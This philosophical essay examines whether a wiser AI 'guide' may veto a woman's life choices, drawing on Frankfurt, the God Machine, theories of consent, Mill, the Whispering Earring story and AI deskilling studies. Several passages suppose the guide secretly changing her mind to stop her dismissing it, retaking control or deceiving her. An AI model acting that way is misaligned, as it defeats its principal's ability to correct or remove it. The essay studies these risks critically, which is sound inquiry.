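Frankfurt imagines a man named Black who wants Jones to perform a certain action but prefers not to reveal his involvement, so he waits until Jones is about to decide. Perhaps Black can predict the decision because Jones's face always twitches before he chooses one way and never before he chooses the other. If Black sees that Jones is going to choose differently, he will change the decision with a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's brain. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Frankfurt concludes that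 Jones is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black, because Black's presence played no part in Jones's action.

Jones's choice is like the 300 choices in which Mara took the option the guide would have allowed. Suppose she stays in nursing because she loves it, and the guide would have vetoed the restaurant. She still deserves credit for staying. But Frankfurt accepts that what Jones does "is not up to him", and the same is true of Mara. She can therefore be fully responsible for a choice and still lack a freedom worth having.

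*Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes a common reply to Frankfurt. Black needs some advance sign of what Jones will decide, and Jones could have given a different sign, so Jones had a small alternative. The reply may save the principle about responsibility, but it wouldn't help Mara much, because if all she can do is give the sign that triggers the veto, she has no control over the guide.

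In a footnote, Frankfurt says that a machine could take Black's place, or even natural forces that involve no will. With natural forces in Black's place, Jones would be just as responsible and have just as few options, but nobody would dominate him. Similarly, a landslide that closed Mara's road would limit her options without dominating her. Pettit's complaint is therefore about Mara's relationship to another agent, not about how many options she has.

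On Sparrow's view, Black's power is wrong whatever he wants it for. On Luck's view, it matters that Black only wants to get his way. Luck might accept a guide in the same position that would intervene only when intervening was right.

### The God Machine

Savulescu and Persson's *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine* (2012) extends Frankfurt's idea to everyone. The God Machine, which they describe again in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), is a computer that monitors every person's mental states and can alter them within nanoseconds without the person noticing. When someone is about to decide to murder, torture or rape, or has just decided to, the machine makes them change their mind or forget the idea. It leaves lesser wrongs such as petty theft alone, because its inventors regard interference as bad in itself and think that only preventing something worse can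 justify it.

The God Machine protects victims, so it isn't paternalistic in the strict sense, and Mill's harm principle doesn't count against its purpose. In a passage that *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* quotes, Savulescu and Persson point out that the law already forbids the serious crimes the machine makes impossible, and they think the absence of victims outweighs any loss.

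In *Better Living Through Chemistry?* (2013), Sparrow objected that the machine dominates even people it never interferes with. The techniques that stop a murderer could control anyone's motives about anything, so in his view the machine removes people's freedom altogether. The philosopher John Harris made a similar charge, comparing life under the machine to slavery. Persson and Savulescu replied that it takes away only a few terrible options, and that nobody calls the citizens of a decent state slaves just because its laws restrict them.

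The two sides are counting different things. Persson and Savulescu count the options that the machine closes, while Sparrow counts the choices it could control:

| Case | Does anyone interfere? | Is an option closed? | Does anyone dominate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slave whose master never gives orders | No | No | Yes |
| Jones, with Black waiting | No | Yes | Yes |
| Jones, with natural forces in Black's place | No | Yes | No |
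| A peaceful person under the God Machine | No | Yes | Yes, according to Sparrow |
| A would-be murderer under the God Machine | Yes | Yes | Yes, according to Sparrow |

Sparrow seems right that the machine dominates people, but "altogether" is too strong if domination comes in degrees, as Pettit thinks. Sparrow also admits that preventing grave harm could justify the machine all things considered. In *Moral Blindness* (2016), Harris objects instead that being good means choosing, for reasons, not to do wrong, rather than just happening to do none. This is a better objection to calling the machine a moral improvement than to using it, since the people it protects would care more about surviving than about their attackers' characters.

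If the guide used the same method on Mara, it would wait until she was about to sign the lease and then make her lose interest. This would be paternalism, and the main defence of the God Machine would not apply, because there would be no victim to protect. Mara would also have less control than if the guide froze her account, because she could argue against the freeze but would have nothing to contest if she thought she had changed her mind.

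### Could Mara dismiss the guide?

On Pettit's account, power dominates people only when they can't control it, so Mara might remain free under a guide she could dismiss, much as citizens remain free under a government they can vote out.

A right of dismissal suits a paternalistic guide better than it suits the God Machine. People couldn't each have a right to opt out of the machine, because would-be murderers would opt out. But if a guide acts only for Mara's good, dismissing it mainly puts Mara herself at risk.

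Persson and Savulescu do propose some collective control. An elected assembly could review which acts the machine prevents, but some acts, such as torturing innocent people, would be permanently forbidden. If members were about to vote to allow one of these, the machine would change their minds. This may be a sensible precaution against a future majority that favours torture, but it means the machine would control the assembly's votes on those acts.

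Mara's right to dismiss the guide would have to work even if the guide wanted to stay. If it would leave only because it had decided to respect her wishes, she would still depend on its permission. It could also behave like Black, waiting until she was about to dismiss it and then changing her mind without her ever finding out. Harris discusses a man who stays in a room without knowing that it is locked, as do Persson and Savulescu, who argue that he stays freely if he stays because he wants to. Perhaps he does, but he still can't leave, and Mara's right is worth little to her if she can't use it.

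Something other than the guide's goodwill therefore has to enforce the right. For example, the guide might be able to reach her savings only through her bank, which might take instructions from her alone. The guide could then freeze the account only if she had told the bank to allow it, and she could withdraw that permission.

A right to dismiss the guide would weaken its ability to protect her. If she could dismiss it immediately, she could escape any veto, so its vetoes would be little more than emphatic advice. If she had to give thirty days' notice, the guide could prevent an impulsive purchase but not a restaurant that she still wanted a month later. A longer notice period would protect her from more of her mistakes but give her less control. If she could never dismiss the guide, the arrangement would depend on whether she can give consent that she can't later withdraw.

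She would also need to be able to manage without the guide. If her landlord and employer dealt only with people whose plans it had approved, dismissing the guide could cost her her home and her job. She would then have reason to please it, like an employee who can't afford to quit.

A guide that Mara dismissed might keep its abilities. If it could take back control whenever it liked, it would still dominate her on Sparrow's account, and he doubts that humans could prevent a superintelligence from doing so. But a guide can be wise without being powerful. One that could only talk to Mara would have no direct way to freeze her account. It might still deceive her, which Pettit counts as interference, and she could only partly guard against this by checking what it told her. If her right to dismiss the guide protected her savings but not her beliefs, the guide would still have some power over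 her, though much less than when it could cancel her lease.

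## What counts as endorsing the guidance

Mara would have less to complain about if she had given the guide its power over her savings herself. So far she hasn't agreed to anything. There are four ways in which she might endorse a veto:

- Prior consent: before she ever thinks of a restaurant, she asks the guide to stop her from risking her savings.
- Present acceptance: the guide tells her that it is about to freeze her account, and she lets it.
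- Later approval: the guide freezes the account against her will, and years afterwards she approves.
- Hypothetical consent: she never agrees, but she would have agreed if she had been better informed or more rational.

### Odysseus, the psychiatric patient and the slave

Odysseus had his men tie him to the mast so that he could survive hearing the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths. Gerald Dworkin argues in an early essay that the men may ignore him even if he claims to have changed his mind, because he wanted to guard against such changes. Philosophers call arrangements like this Ulysses contracts, after his Latin name.

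Some psychiatric advance directives are Ulysses contracts. A woman with bipolar disorder may know that during a manic episode she will feel wonderful, refuse her medication and spend everything she has. While she is well, she can write down what treatment she wants in an episode and ask her doctors to give it even if she refuses at the time. Legal systems differ on whether the doctors may treat her despite that refusal.

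In *On Liberty*, Mill argues that nobody should enforce a contract by which a person sells himself as a slave. His reasoning is that we leave people's choices alone out of respect for their liberty, and this person gives up all future use of his liberty in a single act. Phipps-Morgan (2012), in *Autonomy and Paternalism*, objects that a person can consistently and freely give up her future freedom, since she may care more about the choice she is making now. That is true, but Mill's question is what other people should enforce, and anyone who forces the slave to return is using one past choice to override all his later ones.

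Consent to a guide could resemble any of these cases, depending on its terms:

| Arrangement | What the person gives up | For how long | Can she cancel it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odysseus at the mast | The power to have himself untied | Until the ship has passed the Sirens | Not while he can hear them |
| Binding psychiatric directive | The power to refuse certain treatments | Until the episode ends | Yes, when she is well |
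| Mara lets the guide delay large withdrawals | Quick access to her savings | Thirty days each time | Yes, with notice |
| Mara lets the guide run her life | Every decision | For life | No |
| Slavery contract | Every decision | For life | No |

A Ulysses contract can't be revocable at every moment, because it would be useless if Ulysses could cancel it at the mast. It is acceptable because it covers one decision and soon ends, after which he can judge whether it was a good idea. Mill doubted that people should ever be completely unable to back out of an agreement, unless it concerns money or what money can buy. By that standard, Mara could perhaps lock her savings in a pension for ten years, but she couldn't give the guide irrevocable power to choose her career.

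Even a short contract is hard to apply if the person reconsiders. Phipps-Morgan imagines a dieter who asks a friend to stop her from gorging herself at a feast. At the feast, she decides that dieting never suited her character. Phipps-Morgan holds that the friend should let her eat if she has genuinely reconsidered, but may hold her to the request if she is only tempted. A human friend would struggle to tell the difference. The guide could tell, but it would then be deciding for itself whether it still had permission. A fixed delay avoids this problem, since temptation usually passes within a month, while a considered change of mind usually lasts longer.

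The guide's foresight also raises the standard for consent. Dworkin compares a general agreement to accept protection to a nearly blank cheque, which needs carefully defined limits. Unlike a human friend, the guide already knows what it will have to forbid when it accepts such an agreement. Suppose Mara asks it to protect her savings, and it doesn't mention that this will mean blocking a restaurant she hasn't thought of yet. If she would have refused its protection on hearing this, it would be a kind of trickery for the guide to use her request to justify blocking the restaurant.

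### Accepting a veto or giving in to it

Present acceptance seems the simplest kind of endorsement, but a veto makes a difference only when Mara wants to go ahead with the restaurant. If she freely drops it after hearing the guide's advice, there is nothing to veto. Her acceptance matters most when she is divided, like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who could crave the drug and still be glad that somebody had locked it away.

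She may also accept a veto only because she can't prevent it. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, points out that people often consent to things they don't want. He gives the example of two friends choosing where to eat. One wants to go to his favourite place, but he would rather give in than insist and end up eating alone. If getting his way is worth 10 to him, giving in 6 and eating alone 0, he will give in whenever insisting has less than a 60% chance of working.

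If the guide always gets its way, Mara has no chance of overruling it, so she would give in however much she wanted the restaurant. This would be evidence of the guide's power, not of her own view. Her acceptance counts as permission only if the guide would have backed down had she refused.

### Carter's defence of later approval

Gerald Dworkin suggested that parents who restrict a child are betting that the child will eventually see they were right. In *Paternalism and Consent*, Husak describes four-year-old Billy, who skips his vegetables and eats only his ice cream, whatever his father tells him about a balanced diet. If Billy's father makes him eat the vegetables, he is betting that Billy will one day approve.

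Rosemary Carter extended the idea to adults. Her *Justifying Paternalism* (1977) tries to justify paternalism by the person's actual consent, which may come after the interference. According to Van De Veer's *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (1979), she requires that the person either explicitly consents beforehand, or afterwards explicitly consents or is disposed to do so when asked or when given a relevant piece of information.

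Van De Veer finds it mysterious that consent could work backwards. If Mara has a right to her savings until she waives it, her approval in five years doesn't seem to remove the right she has today. He also objects that a paternalist can never be sure of later consent, because the person might be struck by lightning before giving it.

Chwang replies that consent given beforehand has similar problems. A surgeon may operate without knowing that the consent form was forged. If we excuse her because she reasonably believed she had consent, we should also excuse a paternalist who reasonably expected to get it later. If we judge both by the facts, either can turn out to have acted without consent.

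The guide would know whether lightning was going to strike, so it would never lose Dworkin's wager, but this makes the theory look stranger. Suppose Mara would come to approve of the guide's veto, but only after a year. She would then consent to it if she lived long enough, but not if she died after six months. The guide took the same decision away from her for the same reasons in both cases, so it is odd that her lifespan should determine whether it wronged her.

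The guide also may not have foreseen consent. It foresees that Mara will be content as a nurse, but Chwang distinguishes consent from being glad about the result. If a prankster throws your bag into a river just after a poisonous scorpion has crawled into it, you can be glad he did and still demand compensation. On Chwang's account, consenting afterwards means giving up any claim to complain. Mara could love nursing and never give up her complaint about the veto.

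Suppose Mara does give it up. Chwang tentatively suggests that later consent is a form of forgiveness. That seems a good description, but people forgive wrongs, so her forgiveness wouldn't show that the guide had been entitled to stop her.

Her approval would also conflict with her earlier refusal and her year of resentment. The philosopher Tziporah Kasachkoff asked how many such changes of mind we should take into account. Chwang answers that people also waver before an interference. He mentions Joel Feinberg's proposal that the most voluntary decision should prevail, with the earlier decision perhaps winning ties. Mara refuses the veto calmly, after hearing the guide's forecast. Her later approval may be just as voluntary, but on this proposal it wouldn't override her refusal.

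Chwang accepts that a refusal at the time can outweigh consent given earlier or later, especially when the refusal concerns sex. He thinks someone who backs out of selling his Beatles albums deserves less protection. Mara's refusal concerns her working life, so it should count for much more than a refusal to sell some records.

Later disapproval may matter more than later approval. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* argues that if the man on the unsafe bridge condemns his rescuers, they must not interfere again, but the original rescue was still justified as long as they didn't know he would object. The guide always knows whether someone will object, so it can't use this excuse. Foreseeing that Mara will permanently condemn a veto is a strong reason against it, even though foreseeing her approval isn't enough to permit it.

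### Approval that the guide has produced

The guide might also cause the approval it foresees. Carter tried to rule this out. *A justification of paternalism* (Carter 1974) argues that consent doesn't justify an interference if the paternalist obtained the consent by "warping" the person's preferences, or if it depends on missing information or a logical error. By Phipps-Morgan's account, Carter's later article requires that the interference not cause the consent.

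That condition is too strict if taken literally. Years of nursing will make Mara value nursing more, so a veto that kept her there would help cause her approval even if the guide did nothing else. Billy may come to like vegetables because his father kept serving them. Chwang distinguishes brainwashing, which bypasses a person's reasoning, from an ordinary upbringing, but admits that he leaves the boundary vague.

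C. S. Lewis imagined an extreme case in *The Abolition of Man* (1943), in which a small group of "conditioners" understood and controlled human nature so completely that they could decide what all later generations would value. Lewis thought that earlier teachers had handed on a morality that bound them too, much as grown birds teach young ones to fly. He compared the conditioners, who recognised no such morality, to poultry-keepers, "making them thus or thus for purposes of which the birds know nothing". Later generations might approve of everything the conditioners had done, but only because the conditioners had chosen what those generations would approve of.

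For Lewis, the important difference is whether the teachers are themselves bound by the standard they teach. The guide could pass this test, because it might sincerely believe that security is better for Mara than adventure and want her to see why.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who discusses Lewis in an essay about influencing the values of future people and AI systems, thinks the method matters too. He argues that even if there were a set of true values, it wouldn't be acceptable to brainwash everyone into holding them, just as Christians needn't endorse inquisitions. He also denies that shaping values is always tyranny. If I create Bob, who loves joy, instead of Alice, who loves only paperclips, I haven't enslaved Bob. Breaking into Alice's house while she sleeps and rewriting her brain is different, because Alice, like Mara, already has values and doesn't want me to change them.

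When someone already exists, Carlsmith asks whether she consents to the influence, whether she understands what she is getting into, whether she is free to refuse, and how the influence works. He would be happy for someone to try to change his moral views with thought experiments, but not by adjusting his brain directly. However, if a Nazi is about to kill five children, he thinks it is permissible to shoot the Nazi with a drug that makes him kind. That exception is for protecting other people, so it wouldn't cover Mara.

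Suppose Mara approves of the veto ten years later. How much her approval is worth depends on what the guide did in the meantime:

| What the guide did after the veto | What her approval is worth |
|---|---|
| It erased her memory of wanting the restaurant. | Nothing, because it bypassed her reasoning. |
| It hid the success of a similar restaurant from her. | Little, unless she learns of it and still approves. |
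| It found her a ward where she enjoyed the work. | It is good evidence that nursing suits her, but weaker evidence that the veto was right. |
| It argued its case, let others argue against it, and stopped when she asked. | More than in the other cases, because she could have rejected its arguments. |

Carlsmith points out that young children have few settled values to consult, and that adults' values are still partly unformed too. The guide therefore can't leave Mara's values entirely untouched. A useful test is whether she would have withheld her approval if the veto had been a mistake. If she would have settled into nursing just as happily after the guide vetoed a restaurant that would have thrived, her approval is no evidence that the veto was justified.

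### Gerald Dworkin's insurance argument

Mara might instead have reasons to agree to some paternalism in advance, even though she never actually does so. Gerald Dworkin argues that since we all know that we can be ignorant, weak-willed and upset, it would be rational to take out "social insurance policies" against our own worst decisions. He thinks rational people might agree to restrictions in several kinds of case:

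- The decision is far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible, such as taking an addictive drug that will damage the ability to make later decisions.
- The person is under extreme pressure, as people considering suicide often are. Dworkin suggests an enforced waiting period but no absolute ban.
- The person doesn't understand the danger or doesn't fully appreciate it, as with many smokers.

He adds that the authorities must produce strong evidence of the harm and use the least restrictive method that works, even if it is expensive. It also matters how important the restricted activity is to the person. A seat-belt law barely affects the pleasure of driving, but a ban on mountaineering could take away something central to a person's idea of who she is.

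A policy on these terms probably wouldn't cover the restaurant. Mara is calm, she has heard the forecast, and losing her savings wouldn't damage her ability to make decisions. The restaurant also matters to her much as a mountain matters to a climber. She might well want protection against signing contracts at the end of a night shift, but a short delay would provide it.

Dworkin's rational people keep paternalism to a minimum partly because lawmakers have such resources of "ignorance, ill-will, and stupidity". A far wiser guide has none of these, so rational people might accept more paternalism from it. But the case for leaving mountaineers alone doesn't depend on the faults of lawmakers, so better lawmakers wouldn't weaken it.

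But Mara hasn't bought this policy. If her house burned down, an insurer wouldn't owe her anything just because it would have been rational for her to buy insurance.

### When hypothetical consent matters

Enoch considers this objection along with a second, which he calls the Transitivity Argument. Put simply, it goes as follows:

1. An interference is permissible because the person would have consented.
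2. She would have consented because of certain underlying reasons, such as her wish to go on living.
3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
4. So the interference is permissible because of the underlying reasons, and her hypothetical consent adds nothing to the justification.

One possible weakness is that "because" may change its meaning. The reasons that explain what someone would say may not be good reasons. Suppose an unconscious Christian Scientist would refuse a blood transfusion because of a false belief. That belief can't itself justify letting her die. If it would still be right for her doctors to withhold the transfusion, that must be partly because of what she would have said or the commitments behind it.

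Enoch's own answer relies on the distinction between two kinds of autonomy, non-alienation and sovereignty. Hypothetical consent can matter for non-alienation, because it can show that a treatment fits a person's deep commitments, but it can't give her sovereignty, which requires that she actually have the last word.

Of his examples, Mara is most like the citizen who rejects the authority of the state and may know exactly what he is refusing, since she can speak for herself and has heard the forecast. The unconscious patient can't answer at all, and the man at the unsafe bridge may refuse only because nobody can explain the danger to him in time. What Mara would have said in other circumstances can't replace the answer she has given.

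It might not even favour the veto. Phipps-Morgan discusses the philosopher Danny Scoccia's proposal that interfering with a choice is permissible only if the choice is irrational and the person would agree to the interference if she were fully rational and well informed. Scoccia counts a choice as rational if, given what the person can know, it is likely to satisfy her present desires as far as her moral principles allow. Mara now values the restaurant above nursing, so choosing it is rational by this standard. Scoccia also counts people's desire to run their own lives, which makes their hypothetical consent to interference even harder to show.

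### Ronald Dworkin's endorsement constraint

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, not to be confused with Gerald, gives endorsement a different role in *Sovereign Virtue* (2000), where he defends the view that nothing can make a person's life better unless she endorses it. He contrasts this with the view that good things improve her life even without her endorsement, which only adds to their value. If he is right, forcing someone to pray can't improve her life while she thinks prayer is pointless, and keeping Mara in nursing can't improve Mara's life while she rejects nursing.

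T. M. Wilkinson rejects this constraint in *Against Dworkin's Endorsement Constraint* (2003), and there are good reasons to doubt it. If a nurse has saved hundreds of patients but is too depressed to see any value in her work, it is hard to believe that her achievements add nothing to her life until she recovers. The constraint also has little bearing on preventing harm. Someone who keeps me from breaking my leg seems to have spared me something bad, whether or not I endorse what they did.

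The constraint wouldn't rule out stopping Mara anyway, because she will come to value nursing. Ronald Dworkin allows later endorsement to count, but only if it is genuine and not the result of something like brainwashing, so we must again ask how the guide influenced her. Even if her endorsement is genuine, the constraint is about what makes her life better, not what the guide has a right to do.

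### What could license a veto

Endorsement has to rest on prior consent, because that lets Mara decide in advance what should happen when she later disagrees with the guide. Suppose she once lost $10,000 to a persuasive salesman. After calming down, she told her bank to let the guide hold any withdrawal above $5,000 for thirty days. The guide warned her that this would one day delay her plans for a restaurant, and she agreed anyway. She can cancel this by giving the bank thirty days' notice.

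The guide may then block the payment for her lease for thirty days, however angry she is. It can use hypothetical consent to interpret what she agreed to. If she needed $6,000 for an urgent operation, the guide should release the money, because she would obviously have made an exception if she had thought of it. The guide should also consider her expected later view, and give up the delay if it foresees that she will always regard the delay as an abuse of her request. After the thirty days, her present view is decisive, so the guide must let her pay if she still wants the restaurant.

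A veto without Mara's prior consent could be permissible if she didn't know about a serious danger and nobody had time to explain it. The guide could then rely on what she would have said if asked and on her approval afterwards, as a bystander might at the bridge. But the guide would rarely be short of time, since it knew about the restaurant long before Mara did and could have asked her then for permission to stop her.

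## What a person loses when another always chooses better

Permission would settle whether the guide wrongs Mara by deciding for her, but not whether she is better off. Suppose she asks it to make nearly all her decisions, keeps the right to dismiss it, and finds that each decision turns out better than her own would have. She would have no complaint against the guide, but she might still have lost something.

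### Mill on choosing a plan of life

In the third chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill argues against letting custom decide how a person lives. The people whose experience shaped the custom may have seen too little or drawn the wrong lesson, or their lesson may hold for most people but not for that person. Even if the custom is good and suits him, following it merely because it is the custom develops none of his distinctively human abilities.

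The guide doesn't misread experience, and it knows what suits Mara in particular. Mill says a man can't get a coat that fits unless it is made to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and that fitting him with a life is no easier. But the guide could fit a life to Mara very well, so only the objection about undeveloped abilities still applies.

Mill thinks that judgement, like a muscle, grows stronger only with use. Someone who chooses his own plan of life has to observe, foresee, decide, and then stick firmly to his decision, while someone who lets others choose it needs only an "ape-like" capacity for imitation. Mill grants that a person might stay on a good path and out of harm's way without doing any of this, but he asks what would then be "his comparative worth as a human being".

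Later in the chapter, Mill also claims that if a person has a tolerable amount of common sense and experience, his own way of arranging his life is best simply because it is his.

So Mill holds both that choosing trains a person and that choosing one's own life is good in itself. To separate the two, suppose that the guide makes all Mara's decisions but gives her an hour of difficult practice problems every morning, which keep her judgement as sharp as ever. She has lost none of the training, so if something is still missing from her life, it must be that she isn't the one choosing it.

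The training might matter because Mara will need good judgement later, or because good judgement is part of being an admirable person. A guide that never left would remove the first reason but not the second. Mill clearly accepted the second too, since he thought the first thing human life should perfect is the human being.

Mill also argues that people learn which ways of life are good by watching others try them. He says these "experiments of living" are useful while mankind is imperfect. A guide that already knew how each experiment would end could spare people many of them.

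Mill still thinks it can be right to take advice. He says it is to the average man's credit that he can follow wiser people's lead "with his eyes open", and that the wise may claim only the freedom to point out the way. Mara could therefore follow the guide's advice on Mill's terms as long as she understood the reasons for it, but he would object if she stopped asking for them.

### The Whispering Earring

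In his very short story *The Whispering Earring*, Scott Alexander imagined someone who stops asking. He published it in a 2012 blog post, *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism*.

The earring, a topaz on a gold wire, lies in the treasure vaults of Til Iosophrang. When someone puts it on, it whispers, "Better for you if you take me off." If she ignores this, it never repeats the suggestion, but advises her whenever she has a decision to make. Its advice is always better than what she would have come up with on her own, though not always the best possible. It has no aims of its own and tells her only what will make her happiest, even if that means doing her work badly and going home to bed.

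At first the earring speaks only about major decisions. As it gets to know the wearer, it also tells her when to sleep and what to eat for breakfast, and the breakfast is exactly what she wanted. Eventually it switches to its own language of hisses and clicks, each standing for the movement of one muscle. She learns to respond without thinking, as people jump at a loud noise. She usually ends up rich and much loved, with a large and happy family.

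A book in the city records the lives of 274 people who wore the earring. In the recorded cases, no wearer regretted following the earring's advice, and everyone who disobeyed it regretted doing so.

A sage named Kadmi Rachumion investigates and confirms that the earring's first suggestion is always to take it off. The priests who prepare the dead for burial admit that the wearers' brains are deformed. The neocortex, which does most of our deliberate thinking, has wasted away, while the parts that control reflexes have grown enormous. Rachumion then puts the earring on, questions it for two hours, takes it off, and advises the city to lock it in the deepest part of the vaults. A commentator adds that one must never take the shortest path between two points.

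The earring's first suggestion, that the wearer take it off, is the most puzzling detail. The earring is always right, so its wearers would have been better off without it, despite their wealth and happy families. Every successful wearer disobeyed this suggestion. If everyone who disobeyed the earring regretted it, these wearers must all have regretted keeping it on, unless the book doesn't count the first suggestion. Either way, the wearers may have lost something serious even if every one of them seemed satisfied, because they could no longer notice the loss.

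### Has the wearer gone, or only stopped choosing?

An early commenter on the story wrote that if someone is living such a good life, it hardly matters who. Alexander asked in reply whether the commenter would swallow a parasitic worm that ate their brain, absorbed their goals and then lived about the same life, only better.

Someone who cares about who is living the life can still defend the earring. If the wearer's neocortex has wasted away and she still talks to her children and remembers their birthdays, something else must be storing her memories and doing her thinking, most likely the earring. Many philosophers think a person survives as long as her memories, aims and character continue, whatever they are stored in. On that view, the wearer may have moved into the earring. Another commenter was reminded of Greg Egan's stories, in which everyone carries a jewel that learns to predict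 the brain's responses until surgeons can safely remove the brain.

The comparison with Egan's jewel is weaker than it looks, because the jewel does whatever the brain would have done, while the earring does something better. The earring might contain a perfect model of the wearer and use it only to predict what pleases her, without her living on inside it, just as a scientist could predict everything an ant will do without the ant living on inside the scientist. The story also leaves open whether the wearers' characters changed.

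For Mara's purposes, whether the person survives may not matter much. A chess champion who copied a computer's moves would obviously survive and would win more games, but he would be playing less chess. The earring differs in this way from other aids to good decisions that we welcome. A man with attention deficit disorder may take a stimulant and make choices he is much happier with, but he still weighs the options himself, which the earring's wearer no longer does.

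How much this matters depends on why someone is doing something. Few people would mind if an earring found the cure for a disease, because the point is to have the cure. But people play chess largely to play. One commenter on the story asked what advice the earring could give someone who wants to solve a sudoku by his own reasoning, since telling him where the numbers go would defeat his purpose. Mara probably just wants her tax return done, but the restaurant is more like the sudoku, because she wants to have tried.

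### Do people lose the skills they hand over?

People may lose skills that they stop using, even though real brains don't waste away like the wearers'. Some of the most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen, and they switched it on for some days and off for others.

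Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

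The fall may have other explanations. Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The review *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in this study. It notes that doctors were not randomly assigned to the two periods, so the season, a general trend or a change in the mix of patients could account for some of the fall. The doctors may also have been busier in the second period, since the study includes 1,382 examinations from it, counting those with AI, compared with 795 from the first.

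Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Their measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
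|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors didn't get detectably worse. The inexperienced ones did better with AI, but once the researchers allowed for differences between individual doctors, they performed about as well after it was removed as they had at the start (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). They therefore showed no detectable loss of skill, but no detectable lasting gain either. Some of them did very few examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

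Pedersen and colleagues suggest the two results are compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Relying on AI may make people less attentive for a while without destroying the skill. AI also didn't help the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they may never have come to rely on it.

Even if AI caused the entire Polish result, that doesn't show that patients would be better off without it. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 trials in which AI assistance raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. If both figures applied to the same doctors, they would find adenomas in more patients by using AI in more than about 43% of examinations than by never using it. Likewise, if the guide is always there, Mara's worse judgement need never lead to a worse decision.

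But she is supposed to be able to dismiss the guide. If ten years of guidance left her unable to choose a flat or judge a job offer, she would still have the right to do so but could not realistically use it. The practical version of Mill's training claim is therefore strongest for someone who wants to keep her independence.

The colonoscopy studies are only a rough test of that claim. They measure how well doctors spot growths on a screen, whereas Mill was concerned with judgement and character. The doctors also kept examining patients themselves, while the wearers of the earring stopped doing anything for themselves. We should expect total reliance over a lifetime to do more damage than a few months of partial assistance, but we can't estimate how much more from these studies.

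### What people will pay to decide

If people value choosing for its own sake, they should be willing to give something up for it. This is hard to test in an experiment, since people also keep decisions because they think they will decide better or because they dislike risk.

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) describes an experiment designed to separate the value of making a decision from the value of its outcomes. One participant, the principal, could choose a project and the effort that went into it, or delegate both choices to another participant with different interests. She could make delegation conditional on a minimum level of effort, and the minimum she set showed when she was indifferent between keeping control and delegating. The researchers turned the two alternatives into gambles with the same payoffs and probabilities but no decision to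 make, and asked her what each was worth to her.

Suppose a principal is indifferent between keeping control and delegating. She then values the same two gambles with no control at stake, and puts the one from keeping control at $10 and the one from delegating at $12. (These numbers are invented.) She must have been willing to give up $2 to stay in charge. Dislike of risk can't explain the difference, because it also affects how she values the plain gambles. Bartling and colleagues found that the large majority of participants valued the right to decide beyond what it earned them.

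In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) had participants bet either that they would answer a quiz question correctly or that a partner would answer one correctly. Participants also estimated each person's chance of being right. Based on those estimates, someone who cared only about money would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of cases, but participants did so in 64.9%. On average, they gave up between 8% and 15% of their expected earnings to keep control. Ordinary overconfidence doesn't explain the difference, because the comparison uses participants' own estimates.

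People might want control because they like power over others, don't want others to have power over them, or want to rely on themselves. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, tried to separate these motives in France and Japan, and found that only self-reliance had a significant effect in either country. This fits Mara's wish to be the one who tried. The result is weaker evidence about domination, because a stranger in a laboratory has power over a participant for an hour at most.

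A premium of this size wouldn't justify keeping many decisions from the guide. Suppose again that the guide is right 95% of the time, and that Mara earns something only when the decision is right. If she would give up to 15% of her expected earnings to decide for herself, she should keep only the decisions she would get right at least 81% of the time. If she would be right 70% of the time, deciding for herself would cost her about 26% of her expected earnings, so she should let the guide decide. She might give up much more to choose her own career than to answer her own quiz question, but the experiments don't show whether she would.

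The experiments also leave open whether choosing is good for people. Smokers pay for cigarettes, which shows that they want them but not that smoking is good for them. A desire theorist may count the wish to decide as part of what makes Mara's life go well, while a hedonist will ask whether deciding makes her happier. An objective-list theorist who puts self-direction on the list can count choosing as good for her without evidence from the experiments.

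An unwillingness to pay would also not show that choosing is worthless. Once the earring's wearers respond to its clicks by reflex, they would presumably pay nothing to have their decisions back. Mill complained that most people of his time were indifferent to individuality, which he thought was a symptom of having had too little of it.

Putting a price on a decision also assumes that enough money could make up for losing it. That assumption is reasonable for a quiz, but believers in sovereignty would reject it for Mara's choice of career, and Raz's independence condition may exempt that choice too.

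### Better rules instead of constant help

The earring takes over its wearers' lives because it advises them about everything, but a guide could help people in other ways. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Free to Optimize* (2009), identifies two dangers in strong help. It may break the link between what a person does and what happens to her, and people who believe the help is completely reliable may stop making an effort, like some heirs to enormous trust funds.

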